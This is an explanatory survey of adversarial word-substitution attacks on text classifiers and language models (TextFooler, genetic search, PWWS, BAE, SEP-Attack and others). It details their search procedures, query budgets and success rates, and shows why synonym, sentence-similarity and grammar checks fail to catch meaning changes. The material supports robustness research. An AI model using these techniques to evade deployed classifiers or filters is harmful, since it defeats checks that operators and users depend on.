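The last three words would not have made the list under the threshold of 0.7 that Jin and colleagues state. None of the three candidates that pass brings the score below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps the one with the lowest score, "absorbing", and moves on to "carries". Replacing "carries" with "bears" gives 0.58, "sustains" gives 0.47 and "transports" gives 0.44. The last two change the label, so TextFooler picks the one with the higher sentence similarity, regardless of how far each lowers the score. This is "sustains", at 0.93 against 0.86 for "transports".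 The result is "The absorbing plot sustains a modest thriller", which the classifier labels negative.

The attack needed 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and three for the candidates of each replaced word. Until a candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the permitted word that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label, which need not be the best synonym. Here it passed over "riveting", which was closer to "gripping" than the chosen word was by both measures of similarity.

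### What the sentence check catches

The sentence encoder removes some bad candidates. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the attack without this check replaced "expressive" with "diction" in the review "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With the check, it chose "affective", which is also an adjective. The attack was more successful without the check, reducing BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews to 6.2% rather than 11.5%.

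The sentence check can miss changes in meaning. TextFooler's pseudocode compares each new text with the current version, which may already contain replacements, so several small shifts in meaning can add up. TextAttack's version makes the same comparison using windows of 15 words, and it skips the check for texts shorter than that.

The sentence-similarity threshold also needs correcting. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two sentence vectors in radians. According to TextAttack, the original program omitted the division by π, so its threshold of 0.5 allowed angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. On the correct scale, this is a threshold of 0.84. The sentence check was therefore stricter than the published value implies, whereas the word-vector threshold in the same program was looser.

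### Why an attack has to search

Trying every combination is impractical because even ten words with eight substitutes each give 9¹⁰ = 3,486,784,401 versions of the text. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that 1,000 queries to a commercial cloud classifier cost between $0.50 and $1, so testing every version would cost between $1.7 million and $3.5 million.

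A greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never reverses it, needs far fewer queries. For the same ten words, it needs at most 91: one for the original, ten for the deletions and up to 80 for the candidates. Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries TextFooler made grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, at two to eight per word.

TextFooler saves this work but can miss better combinations. Suppose that in the example "absorbing" and "sustains" together had scored 0.53 instead of 0.47, while "riveting" and "sustains" would have scored 0.45. TextFooler would still have chosen "absorbing" first, because on its own it lowers the score more than "riveting" does, and would never have tried "riveting" with "sustains". In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of label-only attacks. They write that once a greedy search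 has fixed a replacement, it has fewer combinations left to try and can no longer reach some solutions.

### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues avoid committing to one text by working with 60 at a time. The attack builds them with a routine called Perturb, which changes one word:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and leaving out common articles and prepositions.
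2. It takes the eight nearest words within the distance limit.
3. A language model ranks these by how well they fit the surrounding text, and the routine keeps the best four.
4. It queries the classifier with each of the four and keeps the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

The attack creates the first generation by calling Perturb 60 times on the original review. It stops if the best text already gets the wrong label. Otherwise, it copies that text unchanged into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with "children". It draws each child's two parents at random, favoring texts with a higher score for the wrong label. Wherever the parents differ, the child takes either one's word with equal probability, and Perturb then changes one more word. The attack stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded. With four queries per Perturb call, a full run takes about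 5,000 queries.

Unlike greedy choice, recombination can join changes that the attack found separately. It can also undo a change, whereas TextFooler never puts an original word back. Suppose one parent has "absorbing" for "gripping" and "storyline" for "plot", while the other has only "sustains" for "carries". The parents differ in three places, so there are eight equally likely children before the next call to Perturb. One of them has "absorbing" and "sustains" but goes back to "plot". If "storyline" contributed nothing, this child is as effective as the one with all three changes and closer to the original.

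The population also helps find the combination that TextFooler missed. Some of the 60 texts will start by replacing "carries" with "sustains". When Perturb later reaches "gripping" in one of these texts, it compares "absorbing" and "riveting" in a text that already contains "sustains", and chooses "riveting".

### Results on models from 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tested the genetic attack on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before BERT, using IMDB reviews shortened to 100 words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. For comparison, they applied Perturb greedily without a population, which succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words.

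The gap between 52% and 97% probably exaggerates what a genetic search gains over a good greedy one. The greedy baseline picked words at random, whereas TextFooler ranks them first. The gap was also much smaller when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints. The experiment does not separate the effect of recombination from the other advantages of keeping a population.

Alzantot and colleagues also tried the attack on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attack could change only the second sentence, and no more than 25% of its words. These sentences averaged nine words, so the attack could usually replace at most two. It succeeded 70% of the time. In one case, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the classifier's prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction".

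In 2020, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to between 6.6% and 19.3%, depending on the task, and older networks did worse. Changing 3.5% of the words in IMDB reviews reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the ranking of words matters. In a control experiment on BERT, they replaced randomly chosen words but kept the share of changed words and the method of choosing substitutes the same.

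| Task | Original accuracy | After attack, ranked words | After attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Textual entailment | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On film reviews, the attack changed the label of 87% of the correctly classified sentences when it chose which words to replace by their importance to the classifier. Even when it chose them at random, it changed the label of 21%. BERT's decisions evidently rested on a few words in each sentence, and TextFooler's success depended on finding them.

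### Finding the important words with fewer queries

Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word before the attack replaces anything, or 215 queries for an average IMDB review. Several later papers try to reduce this number.

Li and Yang use the results of earlier queries to guide the attack. Their program fits a logistic regression to the texts it has already sent to estimate which words tend to appear in successful attacks. It also records which direction in the vector space lowered the score most and tries substitutes in that direction first. Against BERT on IMDB, this cut TextFooler's average number of queries from 1,134 to 404, with almost the same after-attack accuracy. A variant of the genetic attack cut queries from 6,493 to 212 and after-attack accuracy from 45.7% to 13.6%, but it changed 7.6% of the words, compared with 4.9% for the original attack.

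Another approach is to delete whole stretches of text. If an attack splits a 200-word review in half, keeps the half whose removal weakens the classifier's prediction more, and repeats this, it reaches a single word after about eight rounds, or 16 queries. But Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found that halving took more queries over a whole attack than deleting each word in turn. On IMDB reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the averages were 484 and 425 queries. Halving also changed more words, which suggests that it often picked the wrong ones.

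Belde and colleagues first found the most important sentence and then searched only the words within it. This took 362 queries, about 15% fewer than plain deletion. But against Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, their method needed slightly more queries than plain deletion.

Their results also show that the basic approach still works on newer models. With substitutes from WordNet and no cap on the number of changed words, plain deletion succeeded on 98% of the IMDB reviews that Llama 3 had classified correctly, changing 7% of the words. DeBERTa, a 2020 successor to BERT, was more resistant on IMDB, where the success rate was 70%, but not on Yelp, where it was 95%.

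Deleting a word may also be a poor test of what replacing it would do. Removing "hardly" from "hardly dull" leaves "dull", which has the opposite meaning, so the new score is little help in predicting the effect of a synonym of "hardly". *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the ranking only as a first guess. The attack changes more of the text than the final limit allows, then restores the original words whose replacements helped least. On news topics, raising the temporary limit from 0.175 to 0.200 increased the success rate against BERT from 50.2% to 58.8%, with the final limit fixed at 0.15.

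SEP-Attack searches for altered texts using a group of four substitute classifiers, then sends only the ten most promising texts to the target. The table shows success rates against BERT, with TextFooler stopped after 100 queries.

| Task | TextFooler, 100 queries | SEP-Attack, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 47.1% | 70.2% |
| News topics | 18.8% | 58.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 14.8% | 93.0% |
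| Film reviews, full (IMDB) | 7.1% | 99.1% |

TextFooler does so badly on long reviews because 100 queries are often too few to finish ranking the words. When an attacker has several substitute models and ten attempts per text, hiding the classifier's scores and strictly limiting queries protects it much less than it seemed to in 2020, when Jin and colleagues transferred altered reviews from a single model.

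Liu and colleagues also tested language models used as classifiers. On Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded in 65.0% of cases against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and in 64.4% against GPT-3.5. On news topic classification, the rates were 38.7% and 32.3%. These models are now at least two years old.

Guo and colleagues replace greedy search with random sampling in label-only attacks. Their attack swaps words at random until the label changes, then tries other substitutes in the positions it has already altered. Before spending a query on a new version x′, it compares it with the current version x* and computes an acceptance rate:

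α = min( 1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)] )

The function π is higher for texts that resemble the original, read fluently and were last changed at a position where changes have often coincided with a change of label. The function g adjusts for how similar in meaning the two versions are to the original. The attack draws a random number and sends x′ to the classifier only if α is larger. It usually rejects an unpromising version without querying the classifier, but occasionally sends one, which lets the search leave a dead end. Guo and colleagues tested six models, from BERT to GPT-4o, and report that their attack beat earlier label-only attacks on every measure they used.

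### A genetic attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) returns to genetic search with a method called GAversary. Its main change is to choose candidates that fit the surrounding words, whereas Alzantot and colleagues choose words whose vectors are close to that of the word being replaced. GAversary hides that word, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words nearest to that vector. It then keeps the candidate that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

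This should produce words that suit the context, but they may not share the original word's meaning. For example, "gripping" and "dull" both fit before "plot". GAversary does not filter out such substitutes later, because it places no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with two other attacks. BAE takes its candidates from a masked language model, while A2T uses counter-fitted vectors and ranks words by the model's gradients. On single-sentence film reviews, the three attacks reduced accuracy as follows:

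| Target classifier | Original | After BAE | After A2T | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |

GAversary was weaker on news topics, where BERT's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 73.2%. It also changed many more words than its rivals, just under twice as many according to Singh and colleagues. In its best case, against the convolutional network, it changed 21.4% of the words, compared with 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. Some of the changes are ungrammatical. In one published example, "over the screen" became "over per screen", even though the attack is supposed to leave words like "the" unchanged.

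The comparison leaves out TextFooler. On the same set of film reviews, GAversary left BERT with a higher accuracy than TextFooler did in 2020, even though it changed more of the words (20.7% against 16.7%). The experiments used different training runs, so small differences mean little, but the figures give no sign that six years of work on search had made this kind of attack stronger. The paper is also inconsistent about its settings. According to the text, the population was 60 and nothing improved after 20 generations, but the table of settings lists 30 generations and a population of 20.

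### Substitutes proposed by language models

A large language model can supply the candidates directly, which removes the need for a cosine threshold. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early attack of this type, LLM-Attack, and used a review to illustrate the faults it was meant to avoid. The original review said viewers would be "rewarded with some fine acting". TextFooler changed this to "recompense with some wondrous acting", which keeps the praise but breaks the grammar. BAE changed it to "rewarded with some bad acting", which is grammatical but reverses the meaning.

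A later method uses the target model itself to generate the substitutes. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack that instructs a language model to replace words in a text with synonyms while keeping the meaning. The same model then classifies the result, and the process repeats up to twenty times if the label stays correct. The attack has no word ranking or candidate set to inspect, so the quality of the substitutes depends entirely on how well the model identifies synonyms. Language models have performed poorly on synonymy in tests, which is a reason to check these substitutes as carefully as those from word vectors.

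Researchers still use the older attacks. *Breaking BERT* (2025) applies TextFooler's steps to sentiment classification of tweets, takes synonyms from an online dictionary service, and stops as soon as a negative tweet is no longer classified as negative. *RTD-Guard* (2026) presents a detector for altered texts and tests it against TextFooler, the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, BAE, and PWWS, which uses synonym lists. All four attacks date from 2019 or 2020, so a good result shows that the detector can recognise the kinds of substitutes that attacks produced then.

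## Word senses and why a substitute can fail in its sentence

An attack that fills S(w) from word vectors has the same substitutes for "poor" in "a poor script" and "a poor family", because the set depends only on the word. "Poor" has a different sense, or meaning, in each phrase. "Terrible" could replace it in the first and "needy" in the second, but neither works in both. Jin and colleagues give an example of the resulting errors, in which TextFooler changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of proving that something is true, but not in the sense of displaying an object such as money.

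### One vector for several senses

Word2vec and GloVe learn one vector for each written word from all its occurrences together. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a vector contains when the word has several senses. They imagine somebody going through the corpus and labelling every "tie" as an article of clothing (tie₁), a drawn match (tie₂) or a physical act (tie₃). Training on the labelled corpus would give each sense its own vector. Arora and colleagues argue that the ordinary vector is roughly a weighted sum of these:

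v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃)

For a word whose two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, the weights are

α₁ = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and α₂ = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)

The vector is therefore an average in which each sense counts in proportion to its frequency.

The proof relies on a simplified model of text in which each stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c. The probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v(w)), so words whose vectors point in the topic's direction are more likely. Under this model, a word's vector can be recovered by averaging the vectors of the words in a window around each occurrence, averaging the results over all windows, and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. If 30% of the windows contain one sense and 70% the other, the overall average is 0.3 times the first sense's average plus 0.7 times the second's, and the linear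 transformation keeps these weights.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on artificial words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. With ten pairs, the cosine between the trained GloVe vectors and the predicted ones averaged 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. They also tested real words, using WordNet's definitions and example sentences to estimate a vector for each sense. The average cosine between a word's GloVe vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72, so the formula is only a fair approximation.

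A small invented example shows how the average can lead an attack to the wrong sense. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, and "poor" has the vector (1, 0) when it means "bad" and (0, 1) when it means "short of money". Suppose also that "terrible" has the same vector as the first sense and "needy" the same as the second. If 30% of the occurrences of "poor" concern quality, its vector is

v(poor) = 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.7 · (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

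The length of this vector is √0.58, or 0.76. Its cosine is 0.7/0.76 = 0.92 with "needy" and 0.3/0.76 = 0.39 with "terrible". An attack on the review "The script was poor" would find "needy" first. "Terrible" would not be a candidate, even with the minimum cosine of 0.5 that Morris and colleagues give for TextFooler.

| Share of "poor" meaning "bad" | Vector | Cosine with "terrible" | Cosine with "needy" |
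|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 30% | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 80% | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.24 |

In this example, a synonym of one sense reaches a cosine of 0.5 only if that sense accounts for at least 37% of the word's occurrences. The figure depends on the angle between the senses, but the rarer a sense is, the lower the cosine for its synonyms. The cosine also depends on the training corpus. If the vectors were trained only on film reviews, "poor" would probably be close to "terrible", but researchers usually train word vectors on general text.

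In a similar example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), an attack based on word vectors might replace "poor" with "broke" in the sentence "The restaurant service was poor", although "terrible" would fit. The same paper includes a review in which TextFooler made this kind of error, changing "we had perfect service" to "we assumed faultless services". "Assumed" can replace "had" when the object is a debt, but not when it is restaurant service.

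Averaging a word's senses into one vector does not erase them. Arora and colleagues wrote each vector as a combination of at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000. For "tie", one of the five directions lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another near "wires" and "cables". One near "operatic" and "soprano" was a mistake. In a test that mixed a word's true senses with false ones, 20 in all, their method found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were correct. Non-native English speakers did about as well. But a nearest-neighbour search compares whole vectors, so it does not use these separate directions.

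### Why a thesaurus has the same problem

WordNet lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates this with the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". The synonyms "urge" and "advocate" belong to a second sense, "push for something", as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Changing the review to "I highly urge it" would therefore change its meaning.

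An attack that uses WordNet can still choose a substitute with the wrong meaning if it ignores these sense divisions. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which pools the synonyms of all senses into one set. Like TextFooler, PWWS chooses among them by how far they lower the correct label's score, so it can easily choose "urge" over "commend".

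PWWS also replaces names of people, places and organisations with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label. This can make a text false, as when a news report moves an event to another country, though Ren and colleagues regard the change in meaning as slight. On IMDB reviews, PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by changing only 3.8% of the words.

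### Lexical substitution

Lexical substitution is the task of replacing a word in a sentence with another word that fits there and preserves the meaning. It takes a sentence and a position as input, while a synonym search takes only a word, so the candidate set S(wᵢ) in the notation for attacks becomes S(x, i).

A synonym for a word may not be a good substitute for it in a particular sentence. "Game" can replace "match" in a sentence about a tournament, but not in one about lighting a candle. A good substitute also need not be a dictionary synonym. If a factory makes "many different kinds of chips", "processors" fits well, although the two words are not synonyms in general. For this reason, researchers evaluate a lexical substitution program by comparing its suggestions with words that annotators suggested for each sentence, rather than by using a fixed list of senses.

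Lexical substitution was formally defined as a task in 2002, before the attacks appeared. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, argue that choosing synonyms may not be enough to preserve a sentence's meaning, and that a substitute should fit the flow of the whole sentence. Chiang and Lee say that researchers in lexical substitution may already know about the problems their paper describes, but that these problems had not been widely recognised in research on attacks.

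### How often attacks choose the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news texts that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT topic classifier. The attack had a success rate of 57% and replaced 26,600 words in these texts. For each replacement, a program determined the sense of the original word in its sentence and looked up the new word in WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the original word, such as a different tense. In one text, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "lineage" replaced "blood" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

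They then looked at candidates from other methods. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in another set of news texts, they collected 30 candidates from counter-fitted GloVe vectors and 30 from BERT as a masked language model. They made one BERT list with the original word hidden and another with it visible. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Others |
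|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors gave the most right-sense synonyms, but only about one for every four or five words attacked. Wrong-sense synonyms were more than four times as common. About nine candidates in ten were "others", words that WordNet does not list as a synonym, an antonym or another form of the original.

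Different methods gave different substitutes for "private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The counter-fitted neighbours included "confidential", "undercover" and "soldier", which relate to secrecy or to the army. BERT suggested "google", "ukrainian" and "chapter" when the word was masked, and "personal", "independent" and "public" when it was not. TextFooler replaced "Private Team" with "Privy Remit".

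Chiang and Lee also sorted the replacements that four attacks made against BERT on news topics, since candidates matter only if an attack uses them.

| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
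| Stricter TextFooler | 4.3% | 9.6% | 0% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

The PWWS row covers the same 26,600 words as before but uses slightly different categories, including "others". The pattern was similar for three other target classifiers. On film reviews, "others" made up 88% to 90% of TextFooler's replacements.

### What a cosine threshold removes

A threshold on the cosine between word vectors should remove bad candidates if good ones are closer to the original word. Chiang and Lee tested whether they are by measuring how well the cosine separates synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from each kind of bad substitute.

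A filter can accept every word that scores above a threshold. Its precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and its recall is the share of all right-sense synonyms that it accepts. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it measures the filter's quality without choosing a threshold. A perfect filter has an area of 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 for a random filter.

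| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter was only a little better than chance at removing wrong-sense synonyms. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' account, since a vector that averages over the senses of "recommend" will be close to both "commend" and "urge", and we cannot tell from cosine similarity which one fits a given sentence.

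Chiang and Lee took their test antonyms from WordNet, which also supplied many of the pairs that counter-fitting pushes apart. Their antonym result is therefore weak evidence of how well counter-fitting separates opposites that are not among those pairs.

The area is below 0.5 because other forms of the same word were often closer to the original than its synonyms in the right sense were. Raising the threshold therefore keeps "recommends" and "recommended" but removes "commend". This explains much of the output of the stricter TextFooler, which requires a cosine of at least 0.9. Far fewer of its replacements are "others", but 43% are other forms of the original word. In one example, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

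### Words that fit the gap

A masked language model uses the sentence to generate substitutes. It should give "broke" a low probability in "The restaurant service was ___", which largely solves the problem of substitutes with the wrong sense. But its suggestions, like GAversary's candidates, can fit the gap and still differ in meaning from the original word.

BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, masks the word to be replaced and collects BERT's 50 best predictions for it. They acknowledge that BERT may predict "bad" for the last word of "the food was good". BAE discards predictions with a different part of speech and those that bring the sentence encoder's similarity score below 0.8. Since "bad" is an adjective like "good", it passes the part-of-speech filter, and only the similarity threshold can exclude it.

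Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, chose to leave the word visible. If BERT sees "I like the ___", they explain, "dog" fits as well as "cat". When the original word is in place, the predictions for its position also depend on that word, so they tend to be closer to it in meaning. This is also cheaper, since BERT can produce candidates for every position in one pass. (Chiang and Lee's descriptions of the two attacks swap these procedures.)

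Antonyms remain a problem even when the word is left visible. Li and colleagues write that BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms, so in sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary. They acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words. One of their altered film reviews says "i inordinately recommend it" instead of "i highly recommend it". "Inordinately" means "excessively", which might suit a high price but does not fit this recommendation.

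*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) introduces a third attack, CLARE. It too hides words, but it can also insert a word or merge two into one, for example by reducing "New York" to "York". It chooses candidates using a masked language model and a measure of textual similarity, then takes the one that most lowers the correct label's score.

In Chiang and Lee's count, both ways of using BERT produced fewer right-sense synonyms than counter-fitted vectors did. Both also produced a few antonyms, about one per 500 candidates when the original word was hidden from BERT and one per 330 when it was visible. But an attack favors candidates that lower the correct label's score, and in a film review an antonym is likely to lower it more than any synonym. A single antonym in the list can therefore be enough to invalidate the result if no later check removes it.

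Vladika and colleagues describe the same trade-off in lexical substitution. When the original word is hidden, the model tends to predict words that fit the sentence but are far from the original in meaning, but when the word is visible, it mostly predicts synonyms and other forms of the word itself. Their method, ConCat, gives the model the full sentence followed by a copy with a gap in place of the word. For "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", the gap replaces "jumped" in the copy, and the model fills it.

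ConCat still produced a considerable number of antonyms and ungrammatical forms, so Vladika and colleagues added a filter based on WordNet. Even with the filter, some suggestions changed the meaning. In "I have sent Patti a list", the top three substitutes for "sent" were "given", "written" and "shipped". All three fit the grammar, but "written" changes the meaning because someone can write Patti a list without sending it.

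They also asked 21 people to choose between substitutes for words in 60 sentences. When respondents saw the original word and were offered single replacements, 62% of their answers favoured ConCat's suggestion and 25% favoured the annotators' most frequent suggestion. (Two methods could suggest the same word.) When the original word was hidden, the annotators' suggestions did slightly better, with 41% to ConCat's 38%. The respondents were close colleagues of the researchers, and they judged preference and suitability, which are not quite the same as preserving meaning.

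### Why sentence encoders miss bad substitutes

TextFooler, BAE and CLARE all rely on a sentence encoder to reject substitutes that change the meaning. Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE use. They took news texts that TextFooler had attacked, and in each they replaced one to ten of the words TextFooler had changed. All the replacements in a text were of one kind, such as antonyms, random words or synonyms that matched the word's sense in its sentence. They then calculated the similarity within a window of 15 words, as TextFooler does.

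Similarity to the original text fell as more words were replaced, but it stayed roughly above 0.80 even when the replacements were random frequent words. Attacks often use a similarity threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Texts with antonyms scored almost the same as texts with synonyms, and synonyms that matched the word's sense in the sentence scored the same as synonyms for its other senses. Other forms of the same word scored highest. The scores for the different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

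Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose an encoder just averaged the vectors of the words in a text, and that all these vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other. Replacing k of n words with unrelated ones would then give a cosine of

cos = (n − k) / n

Replacing one word in a window of 15 gives a similarity of 14/15, or 0.93, whatever the new word means. Two replacements give 0.87, which still passes a threshold of 0.85. In a whole text of 39 words, about the average length in Chiang and Lee's data, one replacement gives 0.97. Real encoders are more complicated, but the unchanged words dominate their output in a similar way. Chiang and Lee did find higher similarities when they compared whole texts instead of windows. They note that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

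Better general-purpose encoders did not help much, and one of the strongest available at the time produced a similar pattern. Two smaller models trained on human ratings of sentence similarity were better at distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, but Chiang and Lee report that one of them still could not reliably separate the right word sense from the wrong one. They suggest encoders designed to detect small differences, such as DiffCSE, but did not test one.

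Garg and Ramakrishnan found another sign of this weakness. A version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words had higher similarity scores than the version that only replaces them, yet human readers rated its texts as less natural. The scores may have been higher because inserting words left more of the original text for the encoder to match.

### What grammar checkers miss

A grammar checker could at least catch "Recall Voted". The stricter TextFooler uses an open-source one called LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put verbs into the wrong form. For example, they changed "recommends" to "recommend" and past tenses to forms ending in "-ing". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors, about 22% as many.

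LanguageTool gave no warning for a text that began "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal", where the original had "won", or for one that contained "IBM to hires even more new workers". This compounds the weakness of the word-vector threshold, because a high threshold favours other forms of the original word and LanguageTool then misses most of the wrong verb forms.

Grammar checks have little bearing on word sense in any case. "The script was needy" is a perfectly grammatical sentence.

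### Is WordNet too strict a standard?

The main objection to Chiang and Lee's figures is that WordNet may not list as synonyms many substitutes that readers would accept. "Independent" would read well in the headline about a private space team, whether or not WordNet lists it as a synonym of "private". This matters because the "others" category is large. Chiang and Lee did not have people rate these words, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

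They reply that an attack that claims to use synonyms should at least use words that a dictionary lists as synonyms. They also argue that a word outside WordNet's synonym sets is unlikely to preserve the meaning, and they give examples, many of which are plainly unsuitable. For instance, the counter-fitted neighbours of "team" include "appliance" and "computers", neither of which is a plausible substitute. But examples cannot show what share of the "others" is unsuitable.

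Results from lexical substitution give the objection some support. Vladika and colleagues compared ConCat's three best suggestions with the words that annotators had proposed. In 51% of cases on one widely used test, none of the three was on the annotators' list, although many of the unlisted suggestions seemed suitable. For "Tara fumed", the annotators had supplied more than 20 words and phrases, from "boil" to "seethe", but not "complained", which Vladika and colleagues consider a good contextual replacement. Complaining is much milder than fuming, though, so counting "complained" as a good substitute means accepting some loss of meaning.

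WordNet can also allow unsuitable substitutes. Chiang and Lee admit that a synonym in the right sense may not fit the words around it. In a film review quoted by Ren and colleagues, PWWS replaced "funny" with "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell". Both words concern laughter, but "laughable" is usually an insult.

The objection affects some results more than others. For PWWS, it hardly matters how many of the "others" are acceptable, because they are at most a small category. The weak point in the PWWS result is the program that decided which sense each original word had. If it chose the wrong sense, a good replacement would count as a mismatch, and some bad ones would count as matches. The 75% share is therefore uncertain, although such errors would have to be very common for right-sense synonyms to be the majority.

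About nine-tenths of the replacements made by TextFooler and BAE fall into the "others" category, so these attacks rarely use synonyms in the dictionary sense. The figures don't measure how often the altered texts keep their meaning, because that depends on words that nobody rated.

### Context-aware substitution since 2025

Recent work outside adversarial attacks uses substitutes to find out what a word means in a particular sentence. *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection of texts and word representations for studying how meanings change over time, samples 100 random occurrences of each word and represents each occurrence by the 15 best substitutes that a masked language model proposes. "Match" should have different substitutes in a sports report than in a story about a fire, so the lists can separate senses that a single word vector would mix.

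Some newer attacks also try to use more of the context. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for focusing only on words or short passages, which makes their changes inconsistent or easy to detect. Its method uses pre-trained language models to revise text across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, balancing misclassification against natural wording. A substitution can read naturally and still change the meaning, as "the food was bad" illustrates, so the method's value depends on how well it preserves meaning.

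Other recent papers still choose substitutes without reference to the sentence. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses LIME, a tool that estimates which words influenced a classifier's decision, and replaces those words with their closest WordNet synonyms, much as PWWS does. It warns against replacing words with antonyms but describes no step for identifying a word's sense. In their 2026 attack, Liu and colleagues also define the synonym set as a function of the word alone. *S-GBT* does the same, so "poor" would have the same synonyms in a film review as in a report on poverty.

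## Near-synonyms and the differences that stop them being interchangeable

A substitute can have the right sense and still change the meaning of a text. "Skinny" and "slim" both describe a thin person, but only "slim" is a compliment. Such words are near-synonyms, which are close in meaning but differ in detail, attitude, style or the words they combine with. Even the good substitutes in a candidate set are mostly near-synonyms of the original word, so an attack's validity depends on which of these differences matter for the classifier's task.

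### Degrees of synonymy

The usual test for synonymy is to replace one word with the other and see what changes. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, call two words absolute synonyms if exchanging them never affects truth, communicative effect or any other part of the meaning in contexts where they have their shared sense. No number of successful exchanges can prove absolute synonymy, because a difference in a single untested sentence would disprove it.

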